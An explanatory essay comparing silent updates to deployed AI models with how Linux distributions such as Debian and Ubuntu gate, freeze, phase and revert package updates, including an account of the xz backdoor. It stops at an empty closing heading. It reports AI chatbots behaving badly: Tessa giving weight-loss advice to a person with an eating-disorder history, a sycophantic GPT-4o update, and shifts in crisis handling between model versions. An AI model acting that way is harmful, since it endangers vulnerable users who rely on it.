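# Release channels, freezes and regression tests for updates to deployed AI models

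## What is a silent model update, and why compare it with a Linux distribution?

A silent model update is a change to an AI model already in use, or to the software around it, that is made without telling the people who rely on the model and is not reflected in the model's name. Companies that host large language models revise them many times a year to fix faults, cut costs, adjust the tone or change what the model will discuss. They announce many of these revisions, but not all. Announced or not, a revision can alter the model's safety behavior, meaning what it refuses (including what it refuses unnecessarily), discloses, encourages or does without permission. The makers of Linux distributions have faced a related problem since the early 1990s. These distributions, such as Debian and Ubuntu, are operating systems assembled from thousands of separately written programs. Their makers release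 far more changes than any user could check, and have developed methods for doing so without breaking people's machines.

Suppose a counseling service runs a chatbot for people waiting for a first appointment. Its developers wrote a short program that sends each visitor's message to another company's language model, hosted on that company's servers, and displays the reply. Before the launch, a psychologist read several hundred test conversations. When a visitor hinted at self-harm, the chatbot asked about it directly and gave the number of a crisis line. One morning, although the service has not changed its code, the chatbot answers the same hints with a list of breathing exercises and gives the crisis number to a man who has only complained about his boss.

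This service is invented, but something similar happened to a US charity, according to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023). The National Eating Disorders Association offered a chatbot named Tessa, which researchers had limited to prewritten replies because they thought AI was not ready for these patients. In 2022 Cass, the company that operated Tessa, added a feature that let it compose new answers. In May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had had an eating disorder, asked Tessa for help and was advised to lose one to two pounds a week through a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. The charity took Tessa down within a day of seeing screenshots of the advice. Its chief executive said Cass had never told the charity about the change, and Cass's founder said the contract covered it. The precedent is imperfect because Cass attributed an earlier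 complaint, from October 2022, to prewritten text, but the charity still had to answer for replies that its supplier's upgrade had made possible.

### The parts of a hosted model

A language model consists of weights, billions of numbers that determine which words it is likely to produce after a given text. A long first stage of training on a huge body of text sets these numbers and produces a base model. Post-training then adjusts them to shape how the model responds and what it refuses to do. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this second stage. The company fine-tunes the base model on examples of good responses, written by people or by other models. Then it has the model generate its own responses, rates them by several reward signals (such as whether the answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it) and adjusts the weights to make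 highly rated responses more likely. The mix of signals affects all of the model's behavior, so a revision meant to make answers friendlier may also change how the model responds to a user in despair.

The provider is the company that trains or hosts the model and controls its updates. The deployer is the developer or organization whose application calls the model, here the counseling service. The application sends requests to the model through an API (application programming interface), a channel for requests between programs. Each request includes a model identifier, a short name for the model that should answer. An identifier can be a snapshot, which always points to the same weights, or an alias, which the provider can point to different weights over time. The two can look alike. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, "claude-sonnet-4-6" is a snapshot, but "claude-sonnet-4-5"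 is an alias.

The reply a visitor reads depends on both the model's weights and the serving stack, which is everything else that shapes an answer. The stack includes the system prompt, a block of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's words. The counseling service writes one for its chatbot, and providers write their own for consumer products such as ChatGPT. The stack also includes safety classifiers (smaller models that screen messages or replies and can block them), a router that decides which of several models will handle a request, and sampling settings that control how much chance enters the choice of each word. The hardware and the numerical precision at which it runs the weights can also matter.

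### Four kinds of update

A provider can move an alias, the model name that developers use in their code, to new weights. OpenAI's alias "chat-latest" follows the model in its own chat product, and OpenAI's *Changelog* records new versions behind it on May 28, June 24 and August 6, 2026. OpenAI recommends a different model for production use, so deployers who build on "chat-latest" have had a warning. Other aliases look more permanent. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) traced DeepSeek's "deepseek-chat", a name that stayed the same from May 2024 onward while the company put ten documented releases behind it in nineteen months. An alias move is silent when the provider publishes nothing about it. Even when there is a changelog entry, deployers who don't read it will get different answers from the same model name without knowing that the model has changed.

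Pinning a snapshot protects against that, but the provider can still change the serving stack under the same name. Anthropic keeps the weights of each identifier fixed but says that the router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change, occasionally with "minor differences in observable behavior". Some of these changes appear in public notes. OpenAI reported in February 2026 that GPT-5.2 ran about 40 percent faster on unchanged weights, and in March that it had repaired the component of GPT-5.4 that reads images. Providers disclose other changes only afterward. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company shortened GPT-5.2 Thinking's reasoning time in ChatGPT on January 10, 2026, and by mistake also shortened it for users who had chosen the "Extended" setting. It restored that setting on February 4 and explained the error then.

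People who use a consumer product directly get the provider's default. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, it became the default for everyone logged in to ChatGPT. OpenAI later retrained GPT-5 Instant to respond better to people in distress (October 2025) and rewrote the system prompt behind GPT-5.2 Instant's default personality (January 2026). It announced all of these changes. Routing is harder to classify as silent or announced. *OpenAI faces backlash over secret ChatGPT model switching* (2025) describes paying customers who complained that emotionally sensitive conversations were going to a more cautious model without their consent. OpenAI wrote on October 3 that it had described the routing in a blog post and that ChatGPT would continue to tell users which model was active when they asked. Users who neither read the post nor asked would have noticed only a change in tone.

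Retirement is the one kind of update that a deployer can hardly miss. OpenAI gave notice on June 11, 2026 that GPT-5 would stop accepting API requests on December 11, and named GPT-6.1 Sol as the replacement. A deployer still using GPT-5 has to switch by then, whether or not the new model suits its users. OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests through both models and compare outputs, speed and cost. For the counseling service, this means having the psychologist read several hundred conversations again. In ChatGPT, nobody has to do anything to switch. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-5.1 in March 2026, existing conversations continued on its successors.

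Retirements and changes of default are therefore usually announced but unavoidable, while silent updates are mostly alias moves and changes in the serving stack. Whether an update counts as silent depends partly on how much notice is required. Abraham and Bucknall set a demanding test, calling an update silent unless a disclosure ties the change to a named version and an effective date. A note saying that a model now has a better tone, without naming a version, would fail it. They also found that only two of nine providers explicitly flagged safety-relevant changes in their release notes, so even when an update is announced, the counseling service may not learn about changes in the behavior that matters most to it.

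An announced change of model can matter a great deal in this setting. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) gave three OpenAI models the same scripted conversations and system prompt, and scored their replies from 1 to 10. Between GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini, the score for recognizing a crisis rose from 8.41 to 9.20, the score for avoiding unsafe advice fell from 9.70 to 9.28, and the empathy score barely changed. The scores come from an automated tool made by the first author's company and were not checked against human ratings, and the models differ in size as well as age. A measure can also rise with one update and fall with the next. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) asked successive models 30 suicide-related questions, and GPT-5 answered directly 54 percent of the time, GPT-5.1 68 percent and GPT-5.2 60 percent. Whether a direct answer is good or bad depends on the question, but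 a service that had tuned its chatbot to any one of these models would have had to retune it for the next.

### What a distribution is, and who maintains it

Linux is only a kernel, the core program that lets other software use the machine. A working computer needs thousands of other programs, whose authors mostly work independently. A user could compile each one from source code, but Debian's *Definitions and overview* calls this time-consuming and error-prone for complicated programs, so most people use a distribution instead. The distribution gathers the programs, adapts them to work together and delivers each as a package, a bundle that the user's machine can install, upgrade or remove.

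Debian has more than a thousand volunteer package maintainers, who take software from its original authors, called upstream developers, and adapt it to the project's standards. Debian expects maintainers to track whether their packages qualify for the next stable release, fix serious bugs in the release people already run, and pass users' bug reports and patches back upstream. If a serious bug isn't fixed, the project may drop the package. Users therefore get each program through someone who usually did not write it and who can decline to ship it.

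The counseling service has no such person. Its provider develops, packages and runs the model. Cloud companies that host other firms' models partly fill that role, though they mostly pass on what the provider supplies.

Maintainers of Linux distributions control change through several named practices. A release channel is one of several parallel streams of the same product, ordered from newest and least tested to oldest and most tested. A change may have to spend a minimum time, called a soak period, in an early channel before it moves on. During a freeze, which precedes a release, the project accepts only progressively smaller classes of change. A long-term support (LTS) branch is a release that gets fixes but few new features for years. Many of those fixes are backports, which maintainers take from a newer version and apply to the older one without the newer version's other changes. A phased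 update goes to a growing share of users and can be stopped along the way, and a rollback returns users to the previous version.

Many of these practices exist to prevent regressions, where something that worked or was safe before an update stops working or becomes unsafe after it. To find regressions, developers run a fixed set of tests, called a regression suite, on both the old and new versions. A negative flip is a test case that the old version passed and the new one fails. In the invented example, the hint at self-harm is a negative flip because it no longer brings up the crisis line.

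### The likeness, and three differences

In both settings, many people depend on one supplier and cannot review what it sends them. Debian (2025) updated 44,326 packages for version 13 of its system, which contains about 1.46 billion lines of code. The owner of a Debian machine cannot inspect that much code and so trusts the project's process, and the counseling service is in the same position with its provider. Regulators have noticed this dependence. In a paper for a November 2025 meeting on AI mental health devices, the FDA, the US agency that oversees medical devices, pointed to products built on foundation models that are "intended to change rapidly over time" and may not be medical devices themselves. In *What to expect when models change*, OpenAI acknowledges that even subtle changes in how a model responds may affect people's workflows and conversations.

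The comparison is weak in three places, most obviously because a model has no readable list of changes. Few Debian users read source code, but somebody can, and a maintainer can compare two versions line by line. When Debian (2026) issued the sixth update to version 13 in July, it could say that the update mainly added security corrections, along with a few adjustments for serious problems. It had already published the security advisories separately. Comparing two sets of weights gives billions of small numerical differences, none of which can be read as "asks about self-harm less often". The provider can report only what it meant to change and what it measured. In February 2026 OpenAI described an update to GPT-5.2 Instant as making responses "more measured and grounded in tone", a phrase from which a psychologist could not tell what the model would now say to a suicidal visitor.

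A model's output also varies between runs. Most ordinary programs give the same result for the same input, so a test that passes today normally passes tomorrow unless something has changed. Keeman and Keeman ran each of their conversations five times on each model. In one conversation, a 17-year-old discloses a history of self-harm, and GPT-4o failed to recognize the crisis in the early turns of two of the five runs. A single test of that conversation would more likely than not have passed the model. One test before an update and one after could have shown a regression where nothing had changed, or missed a real one.

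Debian and hosted models also differ in who decides when a change takes effect. The owner of a Debian machine starts the upgrade to a new release, and Debian strongly recommends making a backup and reading the release notes first. An owner who dislikes what the notes say can wait. A hosted model runs on the provider's computers, so once the provider changes it, the counseling service's next request gets the new behavior. The provider's control can also protect users. After an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that it had not proactively announced, OpenAI changed the system prompt within days and then took about 24 hours to return ChatGPT to the previous version. Debian can publish a repaired package just as fast, but it cannot install that package on a machine whose owner never updates.

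## How does a distribution keep a bad change out of a release?

Debian cannot recall a package from the machines that have installed it, so it does most of its checking beforehand. A new version of a program passes through up to four release channels, and Debian publishes what users can expect of each. *Experimental* is a staging area for packages that may not work. Maintainers upload most new versions to *unstable*, where breakage is acceptable as long as they fix it promptly. A program called britney then copies packages from unstable into *testing*, which the project tries to keep close to release quality. About every two years, the project freezes testing, repairs what it can and publishes the result as the new *stable* release. Stable then gets security fixes and other important corrections, but new versions of its programs generally wait for the next release.

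The package xz-utils took this route into Debian 13. It contains tools for compressing files and a library, liblzma, that many other programs load. According to Debian's (2025) changelog, the maintainer Sebastian Andrzej Siewior sent version 5.8.0 to experimental on March 26, 2025. Eight days later he uploaded version 5.8.1 to unstable to fix a flaw that made the decompressor free memory too early. Debian's *News for package xz-utils* shows that it moved into testing on April 9. The move needed nobody's approval because the package had met britney's conditions. It stayed in testing through the rest of the freeze and became part of Debian 13 on August 9.

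### What britney checks

Britney runs four times a day. Debian's *A short introduction to migrations* describes two phases in each run. In the first, Britney checks every package waiting in unstable against a list of policies and publishes a report, called the "excuses", that lists the reasons for each refusal.

The urgency a maintainer assigns to an upload sets its soak period: two days for high urgency, five for medium and ten for low. During the wait, people who run unstable may notice a fault and report it. A new release-critical bug, meaning one that Debian rates critical, grave or serious, stops the package. So does a regression in the package's automatic tests or in its piuparts results, which show whether it installs and uninstalls cleanly. Debian's own build machines must also have compiled the package, so a maintainer cannot submit a program built on a private computer.

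The newest condition dates from May 9, 2026. Gevers (2026) announced in *bits from the release team* that britney now blocks new packages that other people cannot reproduce, meaning that a second build from the same source does not give the same result. It also blocks packages already in testing that stop being reproducible. In a follow-up, Gevers invited maintainers who need an exception to ask for one.

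Under most of these policies, a new version can have faults as long as it is no worse than the version already in testing. If a user files a release-critical bug against a package two days after its upload, britney stops the package at its next run. If the maintainer then finds that the old version has the same bug and records this in the bug tracker, britney lets the new version through. Without this rule, a package with one old, difficult bug could not receive fixes for its other bugs until that one was fixed. The comparison depends on accurate bug records. Debian's *Solutions to common policy decisions* explains that britney's data show which channel a bug affects but not which versions, so a badly labeled report can hold up a sound package.

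Packages that pass the first phase go on to a trial migration. Britney simulates adding the new version to testing and counts the packages that users could no longer install, typically because they need a version of another package that the change would remove. In an example from the documentation, moving the library libaws would have made four packages uninstallable on one type of processor, so britney rejected the move. Britney can also try moving several packages together, which is often the only way to move a library and the programs built on it.

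### Why one upload triggers other packages' tests

Debian's automatic tests are called autopkgtests. Maintainers write them, often by adapting upstream developers' tests, and include them in the source package. They run against the installed package because a program can pass all its build-time tests and still fail on a user's machine. Freexian's *FAQ for package maintainers* gives examples of causes, such as a missing dependency or an essential file left out of the package.

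A new version of liblzma may pass its own tests and still break a program that relied on some detail of the old one. Britney therefore requests the tests of both the uploaded package and its reverse dependencies, the packages that depend on it. According to Lubuntu's copy of Britney's code, it rejects the upload if any of these tests regress. The tests run in testing, with only the new package and whatever it needs taken from unstable, so that a failure points to the upload and not to some other recent change. Similarly, the counseling service's provider could run the psychologist's test conversations before each update and hold the update back if the answers got worse.

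On December 6, 2026, version 5.8.5 of xz-utils had been waiting in unstable for three days. Debian's *xz-utils* page listed tests for eleven other packages, including a printer driver, a video converter and a genome assembler, and most had passed. Britney was blocking the upload because debusine, a tool for building packages, had regressed on one type of processor and needrestart, which finds services that need restarting after an upgrade, had regressed on two. Debusine had passed on every other type of processor with results, so its failure could have come from a fault specific to that hardware or from an unreliable test.

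A regression in a dependent package may come from a bug in the new upload, or from a test that relied on something it should not have. The uploader knows what changed and the dependent package's maintainer knows what the test is for, so Debian urges them to contact each other to find the cause. The uploader is responsible for getting the package through, and Gevers expects them to file bugs against any dependent packages that need updating.

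A regression now blocks a Debian package altogether, but Debian (2018) told maintainers that it would only add to the package's waiting time. An older settings file sets that delay at ten days. The benefit of passing tests has changed less. smcv (2025), in *Re: Questions about hard freeze and autopkgtests*, recalled that passing tests cut the wait for a medium-urgency package from five days to two. Superficial tests, such as checking that a program starts, don't shorten the wait, and neither do tests that the maintainer has marked as flaky, meaning that they sometimes fail for no relevant reason.

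### Flaky tests and manual overrides

A flaky test in one package can block every package it depends on, so adding a test doesn't always help. When a developer was considering a new test during the 2025 freeze, smcv replied that a test that failed even intermittently would make things worse for that package and for others, and suggested trying it in experimental first.

Anyone with a Debian account can request another run of a failed test. If the test still fails, members of the release team can overrule britney with written instructions called hints. A hint can make britney ignore one package's test, let an upload through without its test results, or shorten an upload's wait. Debian publishes these hints, and one release manager's file had 29 lines under the heading "Flaky" in late November 2026. Beside one package the manager had written "still flaky after 4 bug reports of flakiness". Fifteen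 of the lines concerned tests on riscv64, a relatively new type of processor, and many of the comments blamed slow machines or unreliable networks.

Even the Linux kernel, on which everything else runs, has repeatedly entered testing on one person's judgment. Between August and November 2026 the same manager used overrides to let in seven versions of it without requiring all their test results. For several of these the manager also shortened the wait, in one case with the comment "as quite usual". This is partly because the kernel often carries security fixes, and partly because it has so many tests that some are nearly always late or broken.

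An override can also weaken later checks, because britney compares each new version with what is already in testing. In autumn 2026 Debian moved a tool called autopoint into a separate package, and the xz-utils test script, which needed it, began to fail on its first line. On October 13 the release manager set britney to ignore the failure, and the broken test stayed in testing. When xz-utils 5.8.5 arrived in December, its tests failed on all eight types of processor, and britney marked every failure "not a regression". These failures had a second cause, a new upstream test that did not work on Debian's test machines. That problem was harmless, but a real fault in the compressor could have been missed because it would have received the same label.

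### The four stages of a freeze

Britney's ordinary rules let packages into testing at any time, which makes it hard to finish a release, so Debian tightens them in steps. Its freeze policy for Debian 13 had four stages, each with a planned start date in 2025. The table uses an invented example, a program whose maintainer uploads a medium-urgency fix in every stage. The last two columns give the earliest date the fix could enter testing if britney finds no regression.

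| Stage and planned start | What maintainers could change | Upload | With real, passing tests | Without real tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transition and toolchain freeze, March 15 | Nothing large or disruptive; no changes to compilers and other build tools | March 20 | March 22 | March 25 |
| Soft freeze, April 15 | Small, targeted fixes | April 20 | April 30 | April 30 |
| Hard freeze, May 15 | Small, targeted fixes | May 20 | June 9 | After manual review |
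| Full freeze, July 27 | Targeted fixes that meet the release team's criteria | July 29 | After manual review | After manual review |

In the first stage, the release team asked maintainers to hold back the changes that take longest to clean up after. A new version of a widely used library can force maintainers to change or rebuild every program that uses it. Debian calls this a transition, and an unfinished one can block unrelated fixes in all those programs. Britney's rules did not change in this stage, so the release team relied on maintainers to comply.

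During the soft freeze, every package had to wait at least ten days, even if it had good tests. A program that was not in testing on April 15 could not get into Debian 13. One that the project removed after that date for a serious bug could not come back, so maintainers had a strong reason to fix such bugs quickly.

Gevers (2025) reported in *Bits from the Debian Release Team* that the hard freeze began on May 17, two days late. For the next ten weeks, until the full freeze, any change to a package without real tests needed the release team's approval, while most packages with them could still migrate automatically after 20 days. A tested package uploaded on July 10 would still have been waiting when the full freeze began, so it would have needed approval too. The team reviewed every change to key packages, which Debian considers too important to remove automatically, even if the package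 had tests, because a serious bug in one can delay the whole release.

The policy rewards maintainers for writing tests by letting them keep changing their packages with less supervision. The reasoning is that a good test suite replaces part of a reviewer's work, and the release team has few reviewers.

To get approval, a maintainer submits a line-by-line comparison of the new version with the one in testing, explains the problem and describes how they confirmed the fix. The comparison must include changes from earlier uploads that never migrated to testing. The team expects only the changes necessary to fix the bug. It discourages moving files, tidying code or taking a whole new version from upstream, even if each change looks harmless, because every extra line makes the review harder. If unstable already contains unsuitable changes, the maintainer has to undo them first.

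### The xz backdoor

In February 2024 an attacker used the normal route into Debian to distribute a backdoor. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) traces the preparation back to October 2021, when someone using the name Jia Tan began sending useful patches to the xz project. Lasse Collin, who maintained it as an unpaid hobby, was struggling to keep up. Other accounts, probably fake, pressed him to hand over control, and by the end of 2022 Jia Tan could change the code directly.

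On February 24, 2024, Jia Tan published version 5.6.0. Files that looked like test samples for the decompressor contained hidden malicious code, and a script inserted that code into liblzma during the build. The script was in the downloadable release but not in the public code repository. Debian and several other distributions modify OpenSSH, the standard program for logging in to a remote machine, in a way that makes it load liblzma. The backdoor would have let the attacker run commands on their systems without logging in.

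Siewior uploaded the new version to Debian's unstable channel on February 26 and a revised package two days later, with medium urgency. Britney moved the revised package into testing on March 5. The checks described above had little chance of catching the backdoor. The package installed normally, and compression still worked, so tests of compression would pass. The backdoor stayed inactive unless OpenSSH was running under ordinary conditions, and it could detect some of the tools programmers use to inspect a running program.

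One automatic tool, Valgrind, did detect signs of the backdoor. It looks for memory errors, and from March 4 it reported some in liblzma on Red Hat's distributions. Jia Tan offered an innocent explanation and on March 9 released version 5.6.1, with the backdoor altered to avoid the errors. On March 28 the attacker, writing as Jia Tan (2024) in *Sync xz-utils 5.6.1-1 (main) from Debian unstable (main)*, asked Ubuntu to adopt this version as a "bugfix only release". The attacker gave the Valgrind warnings as a reason to adopt the backdoored version, because they could break other people's test pipelines.

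Andres Freund, a developer running Debian unstable, noticed that remote logins used an unusual amount of processor time and that a failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. Freund also remembered some Valgrind errors, traced both problems to liblzma and alerted Debian on March 28. Debian uploaded the older code that day with critical urgency, and it reached testing on March 29. Freund (2024) made the finding public the same day in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*.

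By then the backdoored versions had been in Debian testing for 24 days. Fedora had shipped them in Rawhide, its development channel, and in the beta of Fedora 40. AhnLab's *XZ Utils Library Security Update Advisory (CVE-2024-3094)* lists openSUSE Tumbleweed as exposed from March 7 to 28 and Kali Linux from March 26 to 29. Nader (2024) noted on February 29, in *Please sync xz-utils 5.6.0-0.2 from Debian experimental*, that Ubuntu had automatically copied version 5.6.0 from Debian unstable into its own development process. Ubuntu 24.04 came out in April with the older code. Bonaccorso (2024) wrote in Debian's security advisory, *DSA 5649-1 xz-utils security update*, that no stable version of Debian was known to be affected.

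The design of the release channels explains much of that outcome. Debian's stable release does not normally take new upstream versions, so 5.6.0 could not ordinarily have entered it, and the next stable release was 17 months away. The early channels also worked as intended, since Freund found the fault while using one of them. Tumbleweed had less protection because it is a rolling distribution, which sends new versions to all its users continuously and has no slower channel that receives them later, after faults have had time to come to light.

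But the discovery was lucky. The five-day soak period had ended weeks earlier without anyone noticing a problem, and the backdoor might have gone unnoticed for much longer if its author had made it faster. Fedora 40 and Ubuntu 24.04 were only about a month from release. Debian had more time, but time alone would not have removed the backdoor. A freeze keeps out late changes but does not remove an unreported fault already in testing. Freund said the affected versions were "luckily" mostly in pre-releases.

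The reproducibility rule of 2026 would probably not have helped either. It can reveal a program that does not match its source, but here the malicious code was in the source that Debian received, so a rebuild would have included it. The channels work best against accidental faults, which nobody is trying to conceal. Against a deliberate attack, they mainly limit how many people receive the change before somebody discovers it.

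### What the process costs

The most visible drawback is old software. In December 2026 Debian 13 still had version 5.8.1 of xz-utils, with security fixes, while unstable had reached 5.8.5. Some users want older software, but a freeze also delays work on the following release, because it discourages maintainers from uploading anything to unstable that they do not intend for the release being frozen. *Free software activity in August 2025* (2025), written just after Debian 13 came out, mentions a "very long list" of Python packages with newer upstream versions, many of them needed for the next version of Python. Freexian (2025), a company that pays developers to work on Debian, also described the release as a return to unstable's usual fast pace.

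Waiting can also be a safety problem. Version 5.8.1 of xz-utils fixed a security flaw but took six days to move from Debian's unstable release to testing. Users of Debian 12, the stable release at the time, received a security update to the package on April 5, four days before the new version reached testing. Debian warns that testing does not get timely security updates and advises people who need them to stay with the stable release. A soak period delays even urgent fixes unless someone marks them as urgent or overrides the wait.

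Checks also use computing time. When Debian added support for a new type of processor in spring 2026, it had to rebuild many packages on every architecture, and each rebuild triggered tests. Gevers asked maintainers to be patient with the resulting queue. Several hints in the release manager's file exist only because new tests arrived faster than the machines could finish them.

Volunteers' attention is the scarcest resource. Volunteers have to write the tests, investigate failures in packages they do not maintain, and read the comparisons that maintainers submit during a freeze. Debian's changelog for xz-utils suggests how scarce that attention can be. From December 2020 until the backdoor was discovered, every upload of the package came from someone other than its official maintainer. Siewior, who had made most of those uploads, formally took over the package on March 27, 2024, the day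 before Freund's warning reached Debian.

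## How does a distribution change a release that people already rely on?

Once a stable release is out, people build on it, so the distribution has to fix its faults without disturbing what already works. On a long-term support (LTS) branch, it has to do this for years, mostly through backports.

### What an LTS branch promises

Ubuntu publishes an LTS release every two years and provides security fixes for its core packages for five years. Interim releases come out every six months and get nine months of updates. Ubuntu Pro, a subscription that is free for personal use on up to five machines, extends LTS coverage to ten years and includes thousands of packages outside the core. In November 2025 Canonical (2025), the company behind Ubuntu, announced that a further paid add-on would extend coverage to fifteen years.

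Debian's regular security team supports a release for three years, and a separate long-term support (LTS) team then takes over for two more. The LTS team most recently took over Debian 12, on July 12, 2026 (*Security support for Bookworm handed over to the LTS team*, 2026). Red Hat supports each major version of Red Hat Enterprise Linux (RHEL), its commercial distribution for businesses, for ten years.

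| Release | Standard support | With paid extensions |
|---|---|---|
| Ubuntu 26.04 LTS (April 2026) | 5 years, to May 2031 | 15 years, to May 2041 |
| Debian 13 (August 2025) | 3 years of full support, then LTS to June 2030 | About 10 years, to June 2035 |
| RHEL 10 | 10 years | 14 years, then one year at a time |

Freexian, an outside company, sells extended support for Debian, according to its *Debian Extended LTS*. Customers list the packages they need, and Freexian quotes a price for maintaining them.

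A supported release also changes less as it gets older. Red Hat may add new hardware support and minor features to a major version during its first five years, but plans neither for the next five. Some known flaws may remain unfixed even while a release is supported. Red Hat's standard policy excludes moderate security flaws that score below 7 on a common ten-point severity scale.

Ubuntu's *Principles* distinguishes three meanings of stability: programs don't crash, they behave as their developers intended, and they do the same thing today as they did yesterday. Ubuntu gives the third much more weight in a stable release than it does elsewhere. It counts any change to the user interface as a regression, though it allows changes to behavior it considers faulty and makes exceptions for programs such as Firefox that would otherwise stop being useful. By this standard, an update that made the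 counseling service's chatbot friendlier would need a justification even if most visitors liked the new tone.

### How a backport differs from a new version

Whitehouse (2023), in *Ubuntu Explained*, gives the example of sudo, a program that lets authorized users run commands as the system's administrator. Ubuntu 20.04 came with sudo 1.8.31. In 2021 sudo's developers released version 1.9.5p2, which fixed a security flaw. Ubuntu applied only that fix to 1.8.31 and published the result as 1.8.31-1ubuntu1.2. Users got the fix without the other changes between the two versions.

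The version number can mislead, because 1.8.31 looks older than the first upstream version that fixed the flaw. Whitehouse notes that some security tools get this wrong and that it confuses some security teams. Anyone checking whether a machine is safe has to look up the distribution's own record of patched flaws.

Backporting also means that the distribution ships a combination of code that upstream developers never released. Some of them object and tell Ubuntu that they support only their own complete versions. Ubuntu's *Requirements and rationale* responds that Ubuntu ships code from tens of thousands of projects, which vary in quality and in what they are willing to change on purpose. The team that approves updates values upstream developers' advice but follows Ubuntu's release policy when the two conflict. However, it accepts a small upstream release whole if every change in it would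 qualify separately, or if the project has a credible test suite that Ubuntu can also run on the finished packages.

### How Ubuntu approves an update

Ubuntu calls an ordinary change to a published release a stable release update, or SRU. The developer who proposes one must first show that the fault affects people in practice, because any change might break something else. Examples in Ubuntu's *Requirements* include programs that crash on startup, lose users' data, or stop working because an online service they depend on has changed.

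The developer must normally fix the fault first in the version of Ubuntu under development, and then in any newer release that Ubuntu still supports, so that users who upgrade don't lose the fix. The change must be as small as possible, but Ubuntu does not assume that a small change is safe. It once uploaded the library wxwidgets2.8 with no code changes, but the tools that built the library had changed, and the new build was incompatible with many programs that used it.

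Each proposal needs a public bug report that sets out the effect on users, a test plan and how the update could go wrong. Proposers cannot answer "none" to the question about risks. Ubuntu wants this reasoning written down before the release, partly because angry users and journalists will otherwise assume the worst if something breaks.

The test plan has to be specific enough that two people would carry out the same steps. Ubuntu's example of a bad instruction is "Check that the service still works". One tester might check whether the system lists the service as running, while another might send it a request and read the answer. The first tester could approve an update that leaves the service running but unable to answer, and the author, reviewer and tester could each believe they had done their job. A psychologist's instruction to check that a chatbot "still handles self-harm well" would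 have the same weakness.

A member of the SRU team then reviews the change and its documentation. After approval, the package enters *-proposed*, a release channel for people who choose to test updates early. Ubuntu builds the package there for every type of processor it supports, and someone has to install that build, carry out the test plan and report the exact version they tested. Testing the patch on a developer's machine would not be enough, because the build can also introduce a fault, as it did with wxwidgets.

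Ubuntu would prefer the people affected by a bug to do this testing, but it has trouble finding them. According to its *Standard processes*, it therefore accepts a report from anyone who followed the agreed plan, including the person promoting the update. This is a weakness because someone who wrote both the fix and the plan may overlook the same problem twice.

Meanwhile, automatic tests run on the new package and on packages that depend on it, much as they do in Debian's testing channel. Somebody must resolve or explain every failure. The package must also spend at least seven days in -proposed. According to Ubuntu's *Stable Release Updates (SRU)*, the team finally reads the test reports again and, if satisfied, moves the package to *-updates*, the channel that ordinary users receive.

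Critical security fixes cannot wait that long. Whitehouse explains that they go straight to a separate channel, *-security*, which has no public testing stage. Ubuntu sometimes has to keep a fix secret until an agreed date, because publishing it would reveal the flaw to attackers. Sandecki (2026) writes in *Beyond Mythos* that Canonical's target for the most important security updates is an average of 24 hours, including preparation and testing.

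### Phasing: who gets the update first

When a package reaches -updates, Ubuntu first offers it to 10 percent of machines. Every six hours a program checks for signs of a regression and, if it finds none, raises the share by 10 percentage points. After nine increases, or 54 hours, the update is available to all machines.

Each machine calculates for itself whether it belongs to the current share. Ubuntu's desktop updater did this first. Klode (2021) announced in *Phased updates in APT in 21.04* that apt, the program that installs packages on Ubuntu, would do it too, which brought phasing to servers. A developer posted the exact method in the forum thread of the same name. Apt joins the source package's name, its version and the machine's ID (a code that identifies one installation) into one piece of text. It uses this text as the seed, or starting value, of a random number generator and draws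 a whole number from 0 to 100. If the number is greater than the update's current percentage, apt holds the update back.

Suppose a machine draws 37. It has to wait while the share is 10, 20 and 30 percent, and can install the update when the share reaches 40 percent, 18 hours after the start. The same seed always produces the same number, so the machine gets the same answer however often it checks. Ubuntu also needs no central list of who is in which group. (Because the range from 0 to 100 has 101 whole numbers and 11 of them are 10 or lower, the first group is actually closer to 11 percent.)

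The next version of the package changes the seed, so the machine might then draw 4 and be among the first to get the update. Ubuntu included the version in the seed so that "the same set of users aren't always the ones that find the ...", according to its *Phased updates*. A company can give all its machines the same ID so that they update together. Owners can also choose to receive every update immediately, and phasing doesn't apply to a package that someone installs for the first time.

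Ubuntu watches for regressions through crash reports from users' machines. Its status report for October 7 (Ubuntu, 2026) showed that an update to dnsmasq, a small network server, had reached 30 percent of users of version 22.04 and 20 percent of users of 24.04, and it listed no errors. Phasing stops if crashes become more frequent or if Ubuntu sees a crash that has occurred only with the new version. The share then drops to zero, and apt stops offering the update. A developer who learns of a serious fault some other way can have phasing stopped manually. Staff can also override a false alarm and continue, according to Ubuntu's *Phasing on delivering SRU updates*.

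Setting the share to zero does not fix machines that already have the update. Bacher (2022), in *Point Release process addition*, raised this problem when Ubuntu's release team was discussing whether to withdraw updates that had not finished phasing. He asked whether restoring the earlier version would leave these users on an update that Ubuntu had decided was faulty. He suggested publishing the old code under a higher version number, so that their machines would treat it as an upgrade.

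### Why Ubuntu reverts first

When users report a regression, the SRU team first decides whether the report is credible. If it is, Ubuntu's *Handle a regression* tells the team to stop any phasing still in progress while a developer looks for the cause. It describes stopping the phasing as "easy and risk-free". If the team confirms that it needs to act, it can return to the old code or fix the new code.

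When a released update causes a regression, Ubuntu's rule is to return to the old code. The regression means that the fix was faulty and that testing didn't catch the fault. A second fix would usually come from the same developer and go through the same tests, with less time to write and test it. Until the team has worked out what went wrong in both the fix and the testing, it has little reason to trust another attempt. The old code has known faults, including the one the update was meant to repair, but people were already using it despite them.

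The team may correct the new code instead in three cases:

1. It knows a technical reason why reverting would fail or cause further trouble, or considers that risk too high. The act of updating may itself set off the fault, for example, in which case another update could set it off again.
2. The update has been out for so long that reverting it would now take a useful fix away from many people to help a few.
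3. A team member sees some other good reason that the policy did not anticipate.

The last exception leaves a lot to judgment, but anyone who wants to depart from the rule must explain why. A revert still needs testing, although it skips the seven-day wait, and Ubuntu asks for two people to prepare or check it if two are available. Similarly, the Linux kernel documentation's *Handling regressions* advises developers always to consider reverting the change that caused a regression and reapplying it later with the necessary corrections, since this may be the quickest and least dangerous fix.

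### Two lines removed from OpenSSL

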